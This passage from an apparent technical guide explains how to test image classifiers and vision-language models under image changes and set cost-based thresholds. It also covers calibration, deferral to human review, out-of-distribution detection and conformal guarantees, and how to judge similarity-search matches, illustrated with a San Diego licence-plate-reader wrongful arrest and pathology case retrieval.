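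A public test set may therefore resemble the training data of a web-trained model, even if that data contains no copy of it. New photographs taken at the actual site with the actual camera are a safer test than any public set.

### Vision-language models in 2026

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 such models with openly available weights and between 4 and 30 billion parameters. They used 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which require more specialist knowledge. They altered the pictures in 133 ways and left the questions unchanged. For the nine models in the main comparison, the average losses on MMBench included:

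| Change to the picture | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|
| Turning it upside down | 10.3 |
| Inverting the colours | 10.1 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 |
| Mirroring it left to right | 6.9 |
| Converting it to greyscale | 3.2 |

A strong enlargement was the most harmful change, lowering individual models' scores by 26 to 34 points. Heavy JPEG compression, which is easy for people to notice, lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point on average. How bad a picture looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's score will fall.

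Some of these losses may not be errors. Mirroring a picture changes the correct answer to a question about what stands to the left of the cup, and inverting the colours changes the correct answer to a question about the colour of a car, but the study kept the original answers throughout. An alteration is a fair test only if it leaves the correct answer unchanged, so a tester should drop or relabel the affected questions.

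The labels "mild" and "severe" can also mislead, as glass blur did more damage at the mild setting than at the severe one. Glass blur scrambles neighbouring pixels and smooths the result. The paper lists only one setting for it, the amount of smoothing, so the severe version may smooth away more of the scrambling.

Models can answer many of the questions without a picture. The published averages imply that, with the picture removed, the nine models got about 41% of the MMBench questions right and about 24% of the MMMU-Pro questions, for which guessing among ten options would give 10%. The wording of a question is thus another shortcut. It also makes it harder to detect when a model can no longer make out the picture, because the model still gets some answers right.

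Jia and colleagues tested 22 models on several kinds of misleading picture, including 1,000 photographs in which someone had attached a label with the wrong name to an object. Web captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, which probably teaches models to identify an object by its label instead of its appearance. Versions of CLIP with extra training against tiny, deliberate pixel changes got only 31.6% of these photographs right. They scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A, below ordinary CLIP, although the two kinds of CLIP did about equally well on ImageNet. The protection against pixel changes therefore didn't carry over to wrong labels or to ImageNet-A. SigLIP2 models did best overall.

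Sivakumar and colleagues used an image generator to put known objects in unusual settings. The method starts with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model adds a detail, a filter discards implausible captions, a generator draws the scene, and an object detector checks that the image contains a dragonfly. The program keeps the detail that makes the image hardest for a ResNet-50 network to classify, and builds on it for up to three rounds. One resulting image shows a dragonfly on a porcelain teacup, against a blurred pond and surrounded by tiny planets.

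Accuracy fell by about 45% for image classifiers and about 23% for vision-language models answering questions. Networks not used to select the pictures also made errors on them, so different networks seem to share weaknesses. But the search is designed to find failures, and no person checks the pictures, some of which may be badly drawn. The figures show that a weakness exists, but they are a poor guide to how often it would cause errors in real use.

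### Comparing the same image before and after a change

Average accuracy can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. Paired tests detect these changes by comparing the answers to the same picture before and after an alteration. Wei and colleagues distinguish five outcomes: the answer stays right, turns from right to wrong, turns from wrong to right, stays wrong in the same way, or changes from one wrong answer to another. The loss of accuracy is the share of answers that turn wrong minus the share that turn right.

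Saxena and colleagues give both shares, averaged over models and alterations:

| Questions and severity | Turned wrong | Turned right | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, mild | 1.79% | 1.05% | 0.74 |
| MMBench, severe | 6.33% | 1.78% | 4.55 |
| MMMU-Pro, medium | 3.20% | 2.31% | 0.89 |
| MMMU-Pro, severe | 4.47% | 2.82% | 1.65 |

In the MMMU-Pro row for medium severity, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, although 5.5% of the answers changed between right and wrong. The models initially answered about 36% of these questions correctly, and about one in 11 of those right answers became wrong.

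Some of these changes are probably close to random, because a model that is unsure between two options may switch in either direction after any small alteration. For a single model and alteration, the MMMU-Pro shares correspond to about 17 answers turning wrong and 12 turning right out of 532. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly half the time. With so few questions, a small loss for one model under one alteration is weak evidence that the alteration does harm.

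Paired tests can also track confidence. Suppose a classifier looks at two photographs of dogs, and its operator acts only on answers with a confidence of at least 0.8. It gives the clean photographs 0.9 and 0.6 for "dog". After blurring, one of them gets 0.6 for "dog", and the other gets 0.2 for "dog" and 0.8 for "cat". There are two ways to match these results:

| Which blurred result belongs to which photograph | What happened |
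|---|---|
| 0.9 became 0.6, and 0.6 became 0.2 | The operator loses a correct answer, and an unsure answer turns into a confident mistake |
| 0.9 became 0.2, and 0.6 stayed at 0.6 | A confident correct answer turns into a confident mistake, and nothing else changes |

The averages before and after are the same in both cases. Testers can tell the cases apart only if they know which result belongs to which photograph, so they should record the result for each image as well as the totals.

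*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025; revised July 2026) applies this idea to 13 vision-language models. The team compared the probabilities each model gave to all the answer options before and after 19 kinds of image damage at five levels. Mild damage sometimes raised accuracy while making the probabilities less reliable. Models kept some right answers with much less confidence and became more confident in some wrong ones. The team chose 849 of 4,000 questions, mainly because damage tended to change three small models' answers to them, so the size of these effects doesn't apply to questions in general.

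Pairing also helps a tester decide which pictures to photograph again. For each of 44 classifiers, Wei and colleagues took the pictures it got right and used software to alter each one in 18 ways. They then ranked the pictures by the average probability the classifier still gave to the correct class. The lowest-ranked 20% included 67% of the failures on mildly degraded photographs of a screen and 45% of those on photographs of prints. When the pictures were ranked by confidence on the clean version instead, the figures were 58% and 36%. A random 20% of the pictures would be expected to include 20% of the failures. Under the most extreme conditions for prints, the ranking was barely better than chance.

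This method finds failures cheaply, but the error rate among the selected pictures is far too high to stand for the whole set.

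## Setting a threshold and deciding when the system should not answer

The right threshold for a classifier's scores depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on whether the scores are accurate probabilities. For some images, neither answer is safe enough, and the system should pass them to a person.

### A threshold from the costs of errors

Suppose a classifier gives a probability p that an image shows a disease. Flagging the image costs (1 − p) × C_false alarm on average, and leaving it unflagged costs p × C_miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when p is above

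C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging an image is a 1/21 probability, or about 4.8%, that it is harmful. The operator should then flag an image even if it is 90% likely to be harmless.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule and warns against measuring costs from different baselines. Suppose a biopsy costs 1 whether or not the patient has cancer, and a missed cancer costs 3. A miss then costs only 2 more than a correct alarm, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. Forgetting that correct alarms also lead to biopsies would give 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

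The 4.8% threshold applies to the true probability of disease, whatever the prevalence. But if the mix of classes has changed and nothing else has, the classifier's outputs need the correction already shown for cats and dogs. With two classes, Elkan's formula for it is simplest in terms of odds, p/(1 − p): multiply the odds for the image by the new odds of disease in the population and divide by the old ones. An operator can also leave the outputs alone and move the threshold. For a classifier whose outputs are correct when half of the images show disease, and a miss that costs 20 times a false alarm, the threshold moves as follows:

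| Share of images with disease in use | Flag if the uncorrected output is above |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 16.7% |
| 10% | 31.0% |
| 1% | 83.2% |

An operator who kept the 4.8% threshold at 1% prevalence would flag images with only one chance in 2,000 of showing disease.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested the effect on 30 medical image tasks, with class mixes from even to ten to one. Thresholds tuned on an even mix were no longer the best when the mix changed. On the two-class tasks, correcting the outputs for the new mix reduced the error rate by an average of 25%. The correction required an estimate of the new prevalence but no new labelled images. Of 53 papers that had used the same datasets, only one mentioned such a correction. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*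 (2026), on detecting early cancer in the oesophagus, states that common ways of developing models still don't sufficiently address the problem.

### Calibration

The cost rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, which means that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the test images into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of images. Here is an invented example with 1,000 images:

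| Average confidence | Images | Right answers | Share right | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 480 | 96% | 3 |
| 90% | 250 | 200 | 80% | 10 |
| 70% | 150 | 90 | 60% | 10 |
| 50% | 100 | 45 | 45% | 5 |

The expected calibration error is (500 × 3 + 250 × 10 + 150 × 10 + 100 × 5) / 1,000 = 6 points. A classifier with a low calibration error isn't necessarily useful. If 30% of a clinic's patients are ill, a program that answers "healthy, 70%" for everyone has a calibration error of zero.

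The most common repair is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before softmax. Without scaling, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 2 changes the scores to 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. A program picks the temperature that gives the correct classes the highest overall probability on a separate set of labelled images. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports that temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3.

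Guo and colleagues assume that the images used to choose the temperature come from the same source as the images the system will process. Suppose that, after scaling, a network is right 95% of the time on sharp photographs when its confidence is 95%. On blurred photographs its raw scores may stay just as large, so the same temperature will still produce 95% confidence even if only 70% of the answers are right.

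Temperature scaling also can't correct for a change in prevalence. In a two-class task, it leaves an output of 50% at 50% whatever the temperature, but if prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, that output should become 1%. This is why Godau and colleagues added a constant for each class.

Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, show that calibration can be much worse on images from a different collection. They trained five networks to tell malignant thyroid lumps from benign ones on 5,000 ultrasound images and adjusted the outputs with a separate multiplier and constant for each class. The calibration error was 1.4 points on held-out images from the same collection and 19.0 points on 614 images from another. Part of the increase may come from prevalence, since 71% of the first collection was malignant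 and only 38% of the second. But AUROC, which doesn't depend on prevalence, also fell from 0.94 to 0.79, so the networks were worse at telling the two classes apart in the second collection.

### Refusing the least certain images

In selective classification, the program ranks images by confidence, answers the most certain ones and refuses the rest. Applied to the 1,000 invented images above, this gives:

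| Share answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 185 | 18.5% |
| 90% | 130 | 14.4% |
| 75% | 70 | 9.3% |
| 50% | 20 | 4.0% |

The risk–coverage curve plots the last column against the first. It shows a buyer how many images people would have to review to reach a given error rate. Refusing half of the images removes 165 of the 185 errors but also withholds 335 right answers.

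Penalties for errors and for human review can also determine when the program should not answer. Suppose a false alarm has a penalty of 1, a miss has a penalty of 20, and a review by a person who is always right has a penalty of 0.5. If p is the probability that an image should be flagged, leaving it unflagged has an average penalty of 20p, which is below 0.5 when p is under 2.5%. Flagging it has an average penalty of 1 − p, which is below 0.5 when p is over 50%. The program should answer in those two ranges and send images with p between 2.5% and 50% to the reviewer.

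The curve depends only on how well the confidence scores rank the errors. In a two-class task, temperature scaling never changes that ranking, so it can improve the calibration without removing any errors from the answered images. More elaborate confidence measures don't always rank the errors better. Sadib and colleagues compared the top class probability with a measure of disagreement among their five networks. Averaged over the curve, the error rate was 3.1% with the top probability and 4.5% with the disagreement measure.

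The top probability is less reliable for CLIP and similar models, because these models often assign high probabilities to wrong answers. In *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025) also measured how typical an image's embedding was of training images in the predicted class. Averaging this measure with the top probability separated wrong answers from correct ones better than existing methods did on all five of their datasets, and as few as ten training images per class were enough.

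Refusing to answer when the system's confidence is low can fail when image quality drops. *PathoSafe* (He, Hou and colleagues, September 2026) tested this approach on artificially degraded pictures of blood cells, using a small network that detects malaria. Refusing the least certain half of the cells raised accuracy from about 83% to 93–95% in two runs. In a third run, where the degradation did more damage, accuracy rose only from 61% to 71%.

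### Detecting unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution detector gives each image a score for how unfamiliar it is, and the system refuses images whose score is too high. Three kinds of score are common:

- The top class probability treats an image as unfamiliar if no class gets a high probability. This is unreliable, because softmax can also give a high probability to something outside all the classes.
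- The energy score uses the raw class scores. It raises e to the power of each one, adds the results, and takes the negative logarithm of the sum. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 and raw scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, but their energies are −2.4 and −12.4. Familiar images tend to have larger raw scores and therefore lower energy.
- Distance scores measure how far the image's embedding lies from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance measures it from the average embedding of the training images or of each class, and counts a deviation as larger in directions where the training embeddings vary little.

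For these detectors, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen new image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC summarises all thresholds at once, so an operator can't work out from it how many images the system will wrongly refuse or accept at the threshold in use.

The false-positive rate at 95%, or FPR95, does refer to one threshold, but authors define it in two ways. Some set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then report the share of new images it also accepts. Others set it so that the detector catches 95% of new images, then report the share of familiar images it refuses. He and colleagues' figures fit the definition based on catching 95% of new images. Their new images were blood cells from another site, with a different species of malaria parasite:

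| Score | AUROC | Familiar cells refused when 95% of new cells are caught |
|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | 0.782 | 100% |
| Energy | 0.810 | 73% |
| Distance to the nearest training embeddings | 0.946 | 18% |
| Mahalanobis distance, full version | 0.971 | 16% |
| Mahalanobis distance, PathoSafe's 816-byte version | 0.980 | 10% |

The network has only two classes, which gives the first two scores little information to use, so the gap may be smaller for other classifiers. PathoSafe slightly outperforms the full version because it takes the embedding from an earlier point in the network, not because of the compression.

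Even a good detector mostly refuses familiar images if new ones are rare, just as most alarms for a rare disease are false.

How well detectors work depends mainly on how different the new images are. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026), distance scores on DINOv3 embeddings reached an average AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on nine older test tasks.

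The results are far worse when the new images resemble familiar ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray. More than half show a close relative of their labelled class, such as a different breed. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the best pairing of a detector with a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels still accepted 64.4% of the new ones. No method of any kind accepted less than 51% of them. These images had already misled human labellers, so they are harder than most new images a system will receive, but they are a fair test for tasks such as telling apart similar species, where new images will often look like familiar ones.

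Detectors also miss objects that no person would mistake for the expected ones. In the almond task of *ICONIC-444* (2026), a collection of 3.1 million industrial images, the best detector had an FPR95 of 93.4% for rye flakes, which do look similar, but also 90.6% for wood pellets and 57.6% for cigarette butts.

Published results can overstate how well a detector works if its developers tuned it on the same kinds of new images they later tested it on. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted detectors to examples of new images, then tested them on other images from the same datasets and on a dataset they had left out. When the familiar images came from ImageNet, a detector that used the full embedding had an AUROC of 0.99 on the same datasets and 0.92 on the left-out one. When they came from CIFAR-100, its AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.75, below the 0.81 of a simple distance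 score that required no fitting. The detector had largely learned to recognise particular datasets. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the results in this way. A buyer should therefore test a detector on kinds of new images that the supplier has not used.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing a threshold that comes with a guarantee. To refuse no more than 5% of familiar images, the tester takes these steps:

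1. Collect n familiar images that played no part in training, called the calibration images.
2. Compute the unfamiliarity score of each and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply n + 1 by 0.95 and round up to get a position k.
4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and refuse any new image with a higher score.

With 99 calibration images, k is 95. If a new familiar image comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It passes if it takes one of the lowest 95, so the probability of passing is 95%. This holds for any classifier and any score, but a poor score will also let many unfamiliar images pass.

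The same steps can produce a list of possible classes for each image. The score is then one minus the probability the classifier gives the correct class. For a new image, the program lists every class whose score is within the threshold, and the list contains the correct class at least 95% of the time. An operator can accept lists with one class and send the others to a person. However, the 95% applies to all images together, so more than 5% of the single-class lists may be wrong.

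The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. Images from a new scanner break this assumption, so the guarantee no longer limits how many of them the method will refuse. The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets, so any one set can give a threshold that passes somewhat more or less than 95%.

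### Several cells from one slide

Cells from the same microscope slide share stain and lighting, so they aren't exchangeable with cells from a new slide. A study by He and colleagues used about 3,600 calibration cells from only 30 slides and measured how this clustering affects two guarantees.

One was an upper limit on the error rate for degraded pictures that a small program had first tried to restore. Like conformal prediction, the method behind the limit assumes exchangeable data. It should produce a limit that holds at least 95% of the time. The team checked this by dividing the slides anew 200 times, always keeping each slide's cells together:

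| What counts as one observation | Upper limit on the error rate | Times the limit held |
|---|---|---|
| A cell | 5.4% | 40 of 200 |
| A slide, using its average error | 25.2% | 200 of 200 |

The choice reverses the conclusion about whether restoration helps. The error rate without restoration was 23.9%, so a limit of 5.4% seems to prove that it does. But the valid limit, 26.6% when averaged over three training runs, is above that rate, so restoration may not help at all. He and colleagues estimate that about 38 independent slides would be enough to prove a benefit, while adding more cells from the same 30 slides would hardly help. All 200 divisions reuse the same small pool of slides, so they don't show that the limit would hold at another hospital.

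The refusal threshold was less affected. On average it accepted 95.0% of familiar cells, as intended, but the share ranged from 93.2% to 96.5% in the middle 95% of the divisions. With independent cells and test sets of about 4,000, the range would have been roughly 94% to 96%. The share was below 95% in 98 of the 200 divisions, as expected, since a threshold that is right on average will fall short about half the time. When the team gave each slide equal weight, the share was below 95% in only nine divisions.

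At this threshold, the system rejected 235 of the 4,134 familiar cells (5.7%) in the study's main test set. It also rejected 92.6% of the cells from the other site and 84.3% of pictures of parasite eggs, but no guarantee covers these two figures. A team that wants a guarantee for new patients or hospitals has to calibrate on many patients or hospitals and count each one as a single observation.

### What happens to the refused images

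Images the program refuses go to people, who also make mistakes. In the invented example, if the program answers 500 of the 1,000 images, it gets 20 wrong, an error rate of 4%. If people get 10% of the other 500 wrong, they add 50 errors, and the error rate of the whole process is 7%. People's error rate should be measured on refused images, because these are probably harder than average for people too.

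The number of images sent for review can also rise when a system moves to a new site. Sadib and colleagues' system sends an image to a radiologist if its five networks disagree too much or if the probability of cancer is neither low nor high. With the same settings, it sent 31.1% of images to review in the original collection and 63.0% in a second one. A clinic that had planned its staffing on the first figure would have needed about twice as many reviews as it expected. The paper's summary gives 83.7% for the second collection, but that figure comes from a stricter setting.

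In the original collection, the system also sent a larger share of benign images to review (849 of 1,426, or 60%) than of malignant ones (708 of 3,574, or 20%). The second collection has a larger share of benign images, and at these rates that alone would raise the share of all images sent to review from 31% to 44%. The rest of the increase probably comes from the unfamiliar images.

The same can happen with groups of patients. If a group is rare in the training images, its embeddings may lie further from the training average and its confidence scores may be lower. A system that refuses 5% of all images could be refusing 3% in a group that makes up 90% of patients and 23% in the remaining 10%. This would still satisfy a conformal guarantee of 95%, which applies only to the average across all images. For the smaller group, refusal may mean a longer wait or a second visit, as when a screening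 program in a clinic rejects a retinal photograph. Testers should report each group's refusal rate, along with its error rate among the images the system answered. Setting a separate threshold for each group can even out the refusal rates, but it requires enough calibration images from each group and may let through more errors in the group where the classifier is weakest.

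## What a close match in a similarity search does and does not show

A search for the nearest image always returns one, so a photograph of a fox brings up a cat or a dog if the archive contains only cats and dogs. A distance limit can filter out some of these results, but only if right matches are closer than wrong ones, which depends on what the searcher wants to conclude.

### Six conclusions from one distance

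People use the distance between two embeddings to support very different conclusions:

| Conclusion | Support from a small distance | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Same file | None needed | A byte-by-byte comparison |
| Same photograph, perhaps altered | Strong, if the network was built to find copies | Looking at the two pictures side by side |
| Same scene | Moderate | Fixed details in both pictures, such as cracks in a wall |
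| Same object | Weak if many objects look alike | A plate number, a serial number or distinctive damage |
| Same kind of object | Strong, for kinds that the network separates well | Looking at the picture |
| Same diagnosis | Depends on the disease | Laboratory tests and the patient's history |

Many errors come from treating one type of match as another. A search that is good at finding red sports cars does little to show whether two photographs are of the same car.

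### The likelihood ratio of a match

A match is evidence for a conclusion only if it is more likely when the conclusion is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

likelihood ratio = (chance of a match if both pictures show the same car) / (chance of a match if they show different cars)

Multiplying the odds before the search by this ratio gives the odds after it.

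In an invented city, 100,000 cars pass the cameras in a day. Forty of them, including the suspect's, share one make, model and colour. A search for those features matches the suspect's car and 39 of the other 99,999, so the likelihood ratio is about 2,560. The odds that a given car is the suspect's are 1 to 99,999 before the search and 1 to 39 after a match, which is a probability of 2.5%.

A matching car has a 97.5% chance of being the wrong one, even though only 0.04% of cars match. The 0.04% is the chance that a wrong car will match, so it doesn't show how likely a matching car is to be the right one.

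The probability is still 2.5% if the search returns only one of the 40 cars, provided it was equally likely to return any of them. If there is only an even chance that the suspect's car passed a camera, the probability drops to about 1.25%.

More detail can raise the probability considerably, especially if the detail is rare. If a witness saw tinted windows, and a quarter of the other 39 cars have them, the probability rises to about 9%. A bumper sticker that only one car in 1,000 has would raise it to 96%. These calculations assume that the details are independent. If nearly all red cars of this model have tinted windows, seeing them adds almost nothing.

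### A red Alfa Romeo in San Diego

On the afternoon of 26 November 2025, San Diego police responded to an attempted carjacking in the Golden Hill neighbourhood. Marx and Hargrove (2026) describe what followed in *A Flock license plate reader linked a San Diego man*, drawing on police reports and legal claims. Ten minutes after the call, officers tried to stop a red Alfa Romeo. The driver fled at up to 100 miles an hour, and they lost the car without getting a clear look at its plate.

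A Flock camera in Old Town photographed a red Alfa Romeo 23 seconds after the attempted stop, which had taken place five miles away. The pursued car would have had to travel at about 780 miles an hour to get there in that time. Ariel Beltran was driving the Alfa Romeo, and Hugo Parra was a passenger. A detective who had taken part in the pursuit received the photograph and wrote that he recognised the car by its red paint and black tinted windows.

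An officer in Old Town saw the men leave the car and enter a cigar lounge. He reported that one of them fitted the victim's description, except that his hooded top was white instead of grey. Police brought the victim to Old Town, where he identified Parra by his jacket, beard and skin colour. Officers found no weapon in the car, but took Parra and Beltran to jail.

Beltran got out on bail the next day. Parra could not afford bail and stayed in jail until mid-December, according to the lawsuit described in 10News' *Two men sue the City of San Diego over alleged wrongful arrest* (2026). The Times of San Diego reports that he spent nearly a month in jail. The authorities eventually dropped the charges.

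The victim's identification was not independent of the camera's match, though it may have seemed to confirm it. Police had found these men by looking for a red Alfa Romeo and then for someone who fitted the victim's description. An innocent man chosen this way is more likely than a random stranger to resemble the attacker.

The time of the photograph was much stronger evidence. If the suspect's car could not have reached Old Town by then, the chance of getting this match from the suspect's car is zero, so the likelihood ratio is also zero, however similar the cars look.

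Parra and Beltran are suing the city, alleging that a search for Beltran's own plate would have shown he drove straight from an apartment complex to the lounge. Police and the City Attorney's Office declined to comment, so the available police account of the arrest comes from the officers' reports.

Feature searches can be useful when officers confirm the result by other means. The San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025) gives two examples from early 2024. In one, officers looking for three burglary suspects and a 2005 Ford Expedition used camera records to find the vehicle, where they also found two of the suspects and more than $2,000 in stolen property. In the other, burglars had used a black Volkswagen with temporary paper plates, and a search produced a clear image of its full plate number. These are selected successes from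 a year with more than 140,000 searches, so they can't show how often a search leads to the wrong car.

Flock Safety's software records details such as decals, racks and toolboxes as well as make and colour. The company's *vehicle recognition software for investigation grade lpr* states that the system should help investigators "rule out false leads". Government Technology describes a feature that lets police upload a photograph from any source, such as a doorbell camera, and search for the vehicle in it. This makes searching easier, but the result must still show a detail that distinguishes the car from others of its kind.

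Police also linked two Florida drivers' cars to the wrong incidents, and the drivers spent 12 and 13 days in jail, according to the Institute for Justice, which represents residents suing two cities over their cameras. In November 2026, San Diego's council voted to remove its cameras. Hindmon and Rusch (2026), in *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, link the decision to growing concerns about privacy and abuse by police.

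### Images that match almost everything

Some stored images, which researchers call hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a great many unrelated queries. The plain blue sky that caused problems in copy detection is one example, and a blurred or nearly empty picture can be another.

Hubs are common because embeddings have many dimensions. Suppose the embeddings scatter evenly around an average point, with variance 1 in each of d independent directions. The squared distance between two random images then averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). The squared distance from an image at the average point to the others averages only d.

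| Dimensions | Average squared distance between two random images | Standard deviation | Average squared distance from the central image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 200 | 28 | 100 |

In two dimensions, the central image's advantage is half a standard deviation, so other images are often closer to a query. In 100 dimensions it is about 3.5 standard deviations, so the central image is closer to most queries than almost any unrelated image is. Real embeddings are less regular, and few images lie exactly at the centre, but images somewhat nearer to it than the rest have the same advantage.

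A match with a hub has a low likelihood ratio. If an image appears in the top ten for 5% of unrelated queries, the ratio can't exceed 20, even if the image appears for every query it should match. If an image appears for only one unrelated query in 100,000, the ratio can reach 100,000. An operator can find hubs by running several thousand unrelated queries and counting how often each stored image appears. The background correction used in copy detection also lowers the scores of hubs.

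### Finding similar pathology cases

Pathologists diagnose many tumours by looking at thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. A hospital's archive may contain thousands of these slices with known diagnoses, and a similarity search can find the ones that look most like a new slice.

Two studies give very different impressions of how well similarity search works in pathology. In *Zero-Shot Whole Slide Image Retrieval in Histopathology Using Embeddings of Foundation Models*, Alfasly, Alabtah and colleagues (2024) tested several networks on TCGA, a large public archive. In *Pathology Foundation Models for Training-Free Case Retrieval in Salivary Gland Tumors*, Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues (2026) tested four networks on cases from one hospital, searching with each case in turn against all the others.

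| | Alfasly and colleagues | Roesel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 11,444 slides from 9,339 patients | 974 slides from 137 cases |
| Diagnoses | 117 cancer subtypes in 23 organs | 12 types of salivary gland tumour |
| Part of the slide used for the search | Small patches that a program picks | A region that a pathologist picks |
| Result using the closest match | F1 of 44% with UNI, a leading network | Right diagnosis in 50–63% of cases |
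| Result using the closest five | F1 of 42% with UNI | Right diagnosis in 73–81% of cases |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Both studies calculated their scores for each diagnosis and then averaged them, so a rare diagnosis counts as much as a common one.

Much of the gap in the last row comes from different definitions of success. Alfasly and colleagues counted a search as successful if the most common diagnosis among the five results was right. Roesel and colleagues required only one of the five to be right. If one result has the right diagnosis and the other four share a wrong one, the search fails by the first definition and succeeds by the second. The success rate under the second definition cannot fall as the list gets longer.

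A correct diagnosis can also appear among five returned cases by luck. The five most common diagnoses in the salivary study have about 22 cases each, so five cases drawn at random from the archive would include at least one with a given common diagnosis about 57% of the time. For a diagnosis with only two cases, the figure is under 4%, because one case is the query and only the other can match it.

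Accuracy also depends on how many diagnoses there are and how similar they are. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment*, tested the search system PathSearch on 502 TCGA slides covering only seven broad cancer types. The majority diagnosis among the top five results was right for 92.0% of the slides, and the best existing method was only 2.4 points behind. Telling a few broad types apart is therefore much easier than finding the exact subtype. Alfasly and colleagues' results also vary greatly by organ. With UNI and five results, F1 ranged from 20% for lungs to 76% for kidneys.

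The salivary study probably also benefited from its newer networks and from having all its slides come from the same scanners. The choice of region mattered too. When a program chose the region instead of a pathologist, the right diagnosis came first in about 50% of cases and was among the first five in about 71%, averaged over the networks.

The salivary results are also imprecise. Three of the 12 diagnoses have only two cases each, so six cases determine a quarter of the average score. A different result for one of them would move the score by about four percentage points. Every network ranked a correct match first for both melanomas and both carcinoid tumours, but none did for either basal cell adenocarcinoma. The differences between the four networks were not statistically significant.

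### Missing diagnoses, stains and scanners

Roesel and colleagues left out diagnoses with only one case, because a search with that case could not find another with the same diagnosis. A hospital can't leave such patients out. If 10% of new cases had a diagnosis missing from the archive, the search would still return five cases for each of them, all with a different diagnosis, and a success rate of 81% among five results would fall to 73%.

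The similarity score is only a weak guide to whether a match is correct. In Roesel and colleagues' tests, its AUROC for separating correct matches from incorrect ones was 0.65 to 0.75, depending on the network. Scores from different networks also aren't comparable. Within one family of networks, the smallest gave the highest average score but was the worst at separating correct matches from incorrect ones.

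A close match may also reflect a shortcut, such as a hospital's stain or scanner, rather than the disease. For example, two hospitals might contribute equally to an archive, with cancer in 80% of one hospital's slides and 20% of the other's. A search that recognised only the scanner would then return a slide with the same diagnosis as the query 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

A tester can check for this by excluding every slide from the query's own hospital. In the invented example, success would then fall to 32%. A smaller fall is harder to interpret, because hospitals may also differ in their patients and in how they label borderline cases. The salivary study can't reveal such a problem, because all its slides came from one hospital.

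Even a perfect visual match can point to the wrong disease. Roesel and colleagues note that some salivary tumours cannot be reliably told apart by their appearance. The archive's labels may also be wrong. Roesel and colleagues cite a Dutch series in which expert review disagreed with the original diagnosis in 8.3% of cases.

### What a pathologist gains from five cases

Unlike a classifier, which gives a label, a search gives examples that a pathologist can inspect. Roesel and colleagues' system shows which patches of tissue produced each match, so the pathologist can reject a case that matches only in ordinary tissue around the tumour. If the search returns five cases with two or three different diagnoses, these can also help the pathologist choose which laboratory test to order next. Roesel and colleagues suggest that a shortlist may be less likely than a single label to lead a pathologist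 to confirm a wrong answer, but they did not test this.

Wang and colleagues did test whether similar cases help. Four pathologists first judged 50 slides unaided. A month later they judged the same slides in a different order, this time with the five closest cases from PathSearch:

| Task, 25 slides each | Average accuracy unaided | Average accuracy with five cases |
|---|---|---|
| Grading liver cancer, four grades | 51% | 81% |
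| Finding breast cancer in lymph nodes | 85% | 91% |

All four pathologists improved at grading liver cancer, by 16 to 44 points. The reference cases may have helped them apply the grades consistently, since their agreement with each other also rose sharply. On the lymph nodes, one pathologist's accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, a difference of one slide. Confidence rose for every pathologist on both tasks, including this one, so it was not a reliable sign of improvement.

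Some of the gain may come from seeing the slides a second time. A fairer test would have half the pathologists start with the search results and the other half without them.

### Matching known illegal images

Online services use hashes to find copies of child sexual abuse images that specialist organisations have already identified. This requires judging whether two files show the same photograph, and a small distance between their hashes can be good evidence that they do.

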